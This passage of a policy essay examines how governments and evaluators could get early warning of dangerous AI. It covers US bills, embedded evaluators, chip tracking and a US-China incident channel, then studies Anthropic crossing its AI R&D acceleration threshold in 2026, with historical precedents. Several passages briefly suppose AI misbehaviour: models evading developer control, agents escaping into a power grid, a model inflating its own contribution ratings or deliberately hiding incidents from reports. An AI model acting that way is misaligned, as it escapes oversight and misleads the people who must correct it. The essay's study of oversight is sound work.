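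The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power over development and internal use, unlike a ban on sales, could stop a dangerous model before anyone outside the company had it.

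Anthropic has pitched its own bill to lawmakers. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a version in which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers. The evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The department, and no other agency, could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock, Winter's co-author, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

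Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from the kind of political abuse that worries Winter and Bullock, but causes some delay. A bigger problem is that both bills grant the power only when danger is *imminent*. If a court takes "imminent" to mean a few days, a government that needs two months to organise its response will get its legal power too late. Lawmakers could fix this by tying the power to a measured threshold, as in an if-then commitment.

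Another bill, the planned AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. This might limit the damage but would not prevent the first disaster. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November and will probably press for legislation, but Trump can veto it.

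### People inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can see more than ordinary auditors because they work inside a company and have continuing access to its systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to let some into the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that also calls for external auditors.

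Anthropic has moved first by letting an outside evaluator, METR, work inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space there and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

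Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a company risk report. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

METR published an assessment of the developers' internal risks earlier in 2026, and Anthropic's early-warning threshold is an obvious subject for the evaluators. Their access is the best available answer to the problem Whittlestone and Clark left open in a footnote. But the evaluators can only publish what they find. If they find something alarming, the company or a government still has to decide what to do.

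Employees can also raise the alarm, but they risk their jobs by doing so. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Barnett also lists whistleblower protection among the minimum measures governments should provide. A dispute at OpenAI suggests why it matters. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which could deprive outsiders of an early warning whatever the reason for the dismissals.

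### Following chips and data centres

None of these arrangements would help much with a developer that nobody knows about. To find one, governments would have to follow the chips.

One proposed method uses the speed of light to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 km per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a local company had not gone to Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A late reply would prove nothing, because the network might be slow, and a missing one might mean only that somebody had switched the chip off. But if hundreds of chips stopped answering in the same week, inspectors would know where to go. The method can't show what a chip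 is computing.

American chip policy has changed too often to support this kind of system. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and attached security and reporting conditions to chip exports. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) now lists it as defunct. In March 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a planned replacement. A former official told Freifeld (2026), of Reuters, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. In mid-November 2026 Crowell & Moring thought Congress might still restrict chip exports before the new members arrived.

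Data centres are easier to find than chips because they are large, take years to build and use a lot of electricity. Barnett wants developers to report their stocks of hardware as well as their models' abilities. The abandoned Commerce rule would have produced some of that information in the United States.

### Panels and a hotline

International bodies mostly assess evidence that others have published. The *International AI Safety Report* does this, and so does a UN scientific panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025 to write yearly summaries. Neither can inspect a company or tell a government what to do, but governments that distrust one another may accept the same account of the science from them. Yearly reporting makes them weak as a warning system, because an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold between reports. These bodies are better suited to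 tracking slow changes, such as growing dependence on AI.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if AI agents escaped from an American company and got into a Chinese power grid, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick message through the channel might stop such an accident from leading to war.

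For that to work, both sides need to know what counts as an incident and who will respond to an alert. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen that week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

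### Which of these could warn in time?

| Regime and its status in December 2026 | What is watched, and who sees it | How often | What a bad result triggers | Early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule (abandoned) | Current and planned training runs, large clusters; Commerce Department | Quarterly | Nothing automatic | Yes, for known companies |
| State laws (California's in force, New York's from January 2027) | Companies' frameworks, risk summaries and incidents; state officials, partly the public | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 24 hours to 15 days | Fines for breaking the rules | Summaries might; incident reports mostly record harm |
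| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Models, safety measures and incidents; AI Office | On request, and within days of an incident | Investigation, fines, loss of market access | Possible, but action so far has followed incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers' safety measures and risks; auditors, Commerce Department | Continuing | Emergency order to suspend a model | Yes, unless "imminent" is read narrowly |
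| Embedded evaluators (voluntary, under way at Anthropic) | Internal systems and incidents; evaluators, then the public | Continuous | Publication | Yes, but without power to act |
| Whistleblowers (protected in California) | Whatever staff notice; officials or managers | Unpredictable | Depends on who listens | Sometimes |
| Chip tracking (proposed) | Location of chips; export officials | As often as they check | Inspection, export penalties | Yes, for secret training; no, for stolen or published models |
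| Scientific panels (operating) | Published research; everyone | Yearly | Nothing automatic | Only for slow changes |
| US–China channel (agreed, not publicly defined) | Incidents that one side chooses to report; the other government | When they happen | Not defined | No, but it could stop an incident from escalating |

The regimes most likely to detect a danger early either have little power to act on it or don't yet exist. The AI Office already has strong powers, but it has mainly worked from reports of things that went wrong. A government could close much of this gap by requiring embedded evaluators to tell a regulator when a model crosses an agreed threshold, and letting the regulator suspend the model for a limited time.

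### Cost, secrecy, capture and self-reporting

Thorough monitoring needs many more people than it has now. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but that those examiners work in teams and draw on decades of established practice. Money needn't be the obstacle, since AI companies could pay a levy similar to the bank fees that already fund some American bank supervisors. The harder problem is finding enough people who understand frontier models and don't already work for the companies.

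Companies worry that outsiders will leak their trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that until early October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, though both dispute parts of that account. The parties also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. The usual compromise is to let evaluators see more than they may publish, as METR's arrangement does. This protects legitimate secrets and still lets the public know that something has been withheld. But information about compute or training can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger, and a company has an incentive to emphasize that it is a trade secret. A regulator bound by confidentiality could settle disputes over what to disclose better than either side.

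Evaluators can also become too close to the companies they assess. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and funds the work directly, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's draft bill would allow developers to pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That is only a partial safeguard, because a company can decline to rehire a severe evaluator. Having a regulator collect the money and choose the evaluator would be safer. Regulators can be captured too, which is a reason to let several organisations look at the same company.

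Having several organisations do the monitoring would also help with self-reporting, which nearly every regime in the table relies on to some extent. A fine for concealment gives a company a reason to report the incidents it knows about, but the company can't report those it hasn't noticed. A second source makes it possible to estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, and outside investigators, working separately, find 20, of which 8 are also on the company's list. The company has reported 40 per cent of the incidents the investigators found. If that share holds for all incidents, there were about 100, and 48 of them are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same incidents, as they would if a model had deliberately hidden them.

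## What happened when an early-warning threshold was met in 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its own early-warning threshold for AI R&D automation. Five days earlier, METR had reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had written the threshold down in advance, and METR's staff had checked the readings as outsiders, spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The case is therefore a fair test of watching first and acting later.

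### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for and what it plans to do if it finds them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the speed of progress across all its models.

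Progress counts as doubled if Anthropic makes as much in a year "as one would see in two years at baseline". Doubling researchers' productivity may not achieve this, because if their experiments still queue for the same chips, the models may improve only a little faster. Anthropic compares its speed with two baselines: the progress it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or compute, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the speed-up must seem likely to grow if the trend continues.

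Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything" in its policy. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. None of these plans requires it to stop training. In the policy, Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", as Zinner reports.

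Anthropic had once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. In Karnofsky's terms for if-then commitments, Anthropic had weakened the "then", the action it promised to take, while keeping the "if", the condition that triggers it.

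### A weak case for a sound conclusion

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate.

Much of the argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, so even a better survey would have been weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including its internal tests of research ability.

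Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release showed that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. If METR had had only Anthropic's February report to rely on, it would probably have disagreed, so anyone who trusted that report would have been right partly by luck.

METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anyone. This criticism proved the most important, because Anthropic met its threshold in November through the speed of its progress, when its models still could not replace its researchers. METR had also asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change early. Anthropic cited some in its next report, in August, though it may have already planned to.

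### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to its figures, which Tom's Hardware summarised and described as self-reported and unaudited, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a recurring test, new models have to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast.

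In the August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

In September Anthropic added an automation index. By this measure Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings, which is a serious weakness because a model that overestimates its contribution will inflate the index, and the error would be hard to detect. Using the same data, the writer Benjamin Todd projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The growth is striking even if the ratings are too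 generous, but six months of growth is a poor basis for a forecast more than a year ahead.

### The first call to slow down

Between the risk report and the index, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. Alberto summarises the plan's three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. First, outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Then laboratories in the United States and other democracies would coordinate. Eventually governments would coordinate too, including China's.

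The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic could carry out only the first of the three stages alone, and it promised to do so.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic would do more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI and expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. He concluded that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read the prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. If he is right, Anthropic was telling investors that it needed the same process it was warning about.

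### Eleven weeks inside the company

While Amodei was making his appeal, METR was already measuring how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. This work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised.

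Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and the efficiency of its methods, staff numbers, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR interviewed about 15 employees. It worked from records and conversations, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic could refuse individual requests and sometimes did.

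For its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. It dated each model by when most employees could use it, so that released and unreleased models were on the same timeline. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

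In this case, access to internal data on unreleased models changed the answer as well as making it more precise. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company had recently given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model and its tests. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in speed.

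The estimates that people quoted that autumn don't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own estimate |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Test scores, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Test scores, with those models |
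| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same trend under different assumptions |
| METR, counting all developers' models | 1.4 | Test scores across the industry's models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would be no surprise) | All the evidence METR saw, including what Anthropic later removed |
| Anthropic staff, in polls | About 12 | Their own speed at work, compared with working without AI |

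The last row is the most misleading. Staff gave these answers by clicking on emojis in a chat program, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would have shown how fast people work, not how fast the models improve. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with the tools they now try far more of them.

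### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

The 80 per cent matters because of how Anthropic defines its threshold. Suppose the company is progressing exactly twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. Comparing this year's progress with the company's past progress gives a factor of 2, but comparing it with the same year without AI gives 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The policy mentions both comparisons, so two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree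 about whether the company had met its threshold.

The 1.9 is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include or how to weigh tests of different difficulty, and most of METR's alternative calculations fitted the data about equally well. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from unusually slow early progress, which makes later progress look fast by comparison. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit this explanation if the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another explanation METR considered is that rivals train their models more closely for the tests.

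METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists reasons to suspect errors in both directions. The index covers tasks that a computer can check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated how much more useful models had become. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would halt progress within the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Most of the team, but not all, agreed about the doubling.

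Anthropic was probably speeding up, and AI was probably the main reason, but the evidence can't distinguish a speed-up of 1.6 from one of 2.4.

### The evidence readers didn't get

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Its conclusions did depend on it, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

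Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

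The second reason deserves some weight. If a particular method explains the speed-up, a report describing it would help every rival speed up too, and nobody could withdraw the method afterwards. That justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a government, which could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the report.

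### Had it already happened in July?

On the same day, METR published a second document, about the August risk report. METR had read the private version, which was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

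METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". It also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

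"Less than 2" was a defensible but poor description of 1.97, because it suggested a comfortable margin when the difference was far smaller than the uncertainty. A company making decisions with measurements this rough needs a rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic had promised to act unless it could show that the speed-up was below 2, it would have had to act in August, whereas a promise to act only once it could show that the speed-up was above 2 might still not have required action.

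Anthropic could instead have set a lower threshold. The top of METR's interval is about 1.5 times its central estimate (2.8 ÷ 1.9). If a company's estimate could be too low by that much, the company would have to act at about 1.4 to be fairly sure of catching a true doubling. The estimate Anthropic published in September, at least 1.5, was already above that level.

### A finding in a prospectus

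The public learned from Anthropic's prospectus for investors that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October and amended it twice, and Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

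The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic said it didn't believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers only that model, while the filing covers the company's overall pace, including what it expects from later models.

Allowing a forecast to count was sensible because it gives earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it had removed from METR's report. The company didn't say which models it meant, how much faster it expected to go, or when. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom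 or on its policy page.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, went further than Anthropic. Based on her reading of the report and the policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold and that no forecasts were needed to show it.

Anthropic probably made the bluntest of these statements because of securities law. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued, so it has a strong reason to disclose the risks it knows about. That helped the public in November, but the rules exist to protect people who buy shares, and a company that isn't selling shares has much less reason to be so frank.

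According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also said in the 2 November filing that it didn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changing the scaling policy to keep people in control.

### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would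 take longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

Amodei also described a new internal rule that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, according to the account of the essay in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

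A simplified example shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new generation of models, and each generation helps it build the next in half the time. It needs six months, then three, then six weeks, and so on, and finishes ten generations in just under a year. If every new model has to wait 14 days before it can help, the ten generations take about 16 months. If the wait is 75 days, they take about 34 months. Generations can't arrive more often than the wait allows, however fast the research becomes, so the rule slows a company most when its research is moving fastest and only slightly while AI is still a modest help.

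The example makes the policy look better than it is, because older models can keep doing research while the new one waits. A developer could also relabel some of its work as safety research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety and also make the model more capable. The 14-day wait may also be too short to have much effect for now. Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October, so a two-week wait would have covered only part of the time between them. With a 90-day wait, it would probably have finished a newer model before it could use the previous one for research.

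Amodei still rejects a halt, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He puts the American companies' lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and each wait delayed American companies by its full length, a law with a 90-day wait could use up a six-month lead in two generations of models. With a 60-day wait and a 12-month lead, it would take six generations. Amodei wants to slow China too, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

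### Too weak, or unwarranted?

Mowshowitz thinks even this is far too little. He agrees with much of what Amodei wants from Congress, including mandatory audits and leaving states free to pass stricter laws. But he considers Anthropic's idea of responsible behaviour "woefully inadequate", and says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes powerful AI can be safe, or how the company would notice if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every country joined it. An answer would help distinguish the objection that rivals would cheat from the belief that nobody needs to stop.

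Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay means anything. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, nobody outside will see the training start, and the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, which told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of the weights. It had also released two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The author accepts that the delay is probably real, since lying about it in a prospectus would be risky, but sees it as a small sacrifice that the company has turned into publicity.

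The point about checking is strong, and Anthropic could answer it by letting an embedded evaluator confirm the dates. The suspicion about motives is harder to assess. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company. Anthropic was joining widely followed stock indexes that evening, and funds that track them had to buy its shares whatever Amodei wrote.

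Other critics think the plan itself is dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Winter and Bullock share this worry about abuse of power, and a right of appeal to a judge would partly address it. Le Pogam also fears that the leading companies will write rules that keep newcomers out. A waiting period seems a poor way to do that, since it would apply only to companies that had already built a frontier model and would set back the fastest-moving ones most.

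The sceptics' best evidence is what Anthropic's competitors did. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to the plan, points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google doesn't wait, Anthropic's restraint may mainly change which company is ahead. That is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, but Amodei, unlike the sceptics, concludes from it that the law should bind all the companies.

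### What the monitoring changed

The monitoring worked fairly well as measurement. METR found an acceleration that outsiders couldn't have seen from released models, and it corrected a public report that had understated the speed-up. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR do so.

The warning was slow. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days passed before it said so. At twice the old pace, the company would have made progress in that time that used to take almost eight months. The delay did no known harm, and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But the threshold exists to provide warning, and a delay of nearly four months is a large part of the 11 months that the earlier lead-time calculations allowed for measuring, checking and responding.

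It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's response the threshold caused. The company disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October, before METR published anything and two weeks before it declared the threshold met. The same internal data may have prompted both decisions, but the delay can't have been a reaction to the declaration. The 14-day rule is more likely to have been one, since it directly concerns models that help to build their successors and the company announced it afterwards. But Anthropic had not promised to take either step at the threshold, so it could drop both without breaking any promise it had made about the threshold.

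California's SB 53 may not close this gap. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law, separate from its scaling policy. The state can hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but it is much less clear that the state could enforce the scaling policy, which contains the threshold.

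## Have warnings about technologies been acted on in time?

Nobody could have forced Anthropic to respond when it met its early-warning threshold. The argument for monitoring depends on somebody acting on a warning, and earlier technologies give some evidence of how often and how quickly people do. For each technology, we can ask when the first serious warning came, when specialists accepted the evidence, when governments took binding action, and how much harm happened in between.

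### Seven months without the riskiest experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They admitted that nobody had shown these experiments to be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

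In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed. Containment included physical measures, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and the use of bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments altogether. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants. The guidelines didn't bind private companies. Congress considered laws to cover those companies but passed none.

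This short halt made monitoring possible, because once the precautions existed, researchers could do the experiments in containment and find out how dangerous they were. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages as such results came in, and nobody has traced an outbreak to an escaped recombinant organism. The official rules took nearly two years to write, but the delay did little harm because the most worrying experiments had already stopped.

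The organisers at Asilomar chose to leave biological weapons off the agenda. The episode is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to prevent accidents, but not that anyone can prevent deliberate misuse in the same way.

### The hole that nobody had predicted

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but worldwide production for other uses continued.

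The evidence then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone. It lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A government waiting for the science to settle could reasonably have concluded that action had become less urgent.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Monitoring found the ozone hole, but partly because someone had kept a ground instrument running since the 1950s.

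Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after Farman's paper and before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole. At first the treaty only required countries to halve their CFC consumption by about 1999, but it also required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments used them to agree on a complete phase-out. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. In 2022 scientists advising the treaty's members expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

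### A century of asbestos

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, covers the history of asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among textile workers at one factory. Officials published both reports, but no new rules resulted.

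In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about two-thirds of the longest-serving workers. Parliament approved dust controls the next year, but they covered factories that processed asbestos and left out the builders and insulators who used it. The epidemiologist Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and some of their patients had lived near a mine but never worked in one. Britain kept importing large amounts for another two decades and banned the last type of asbestos only in 1999.

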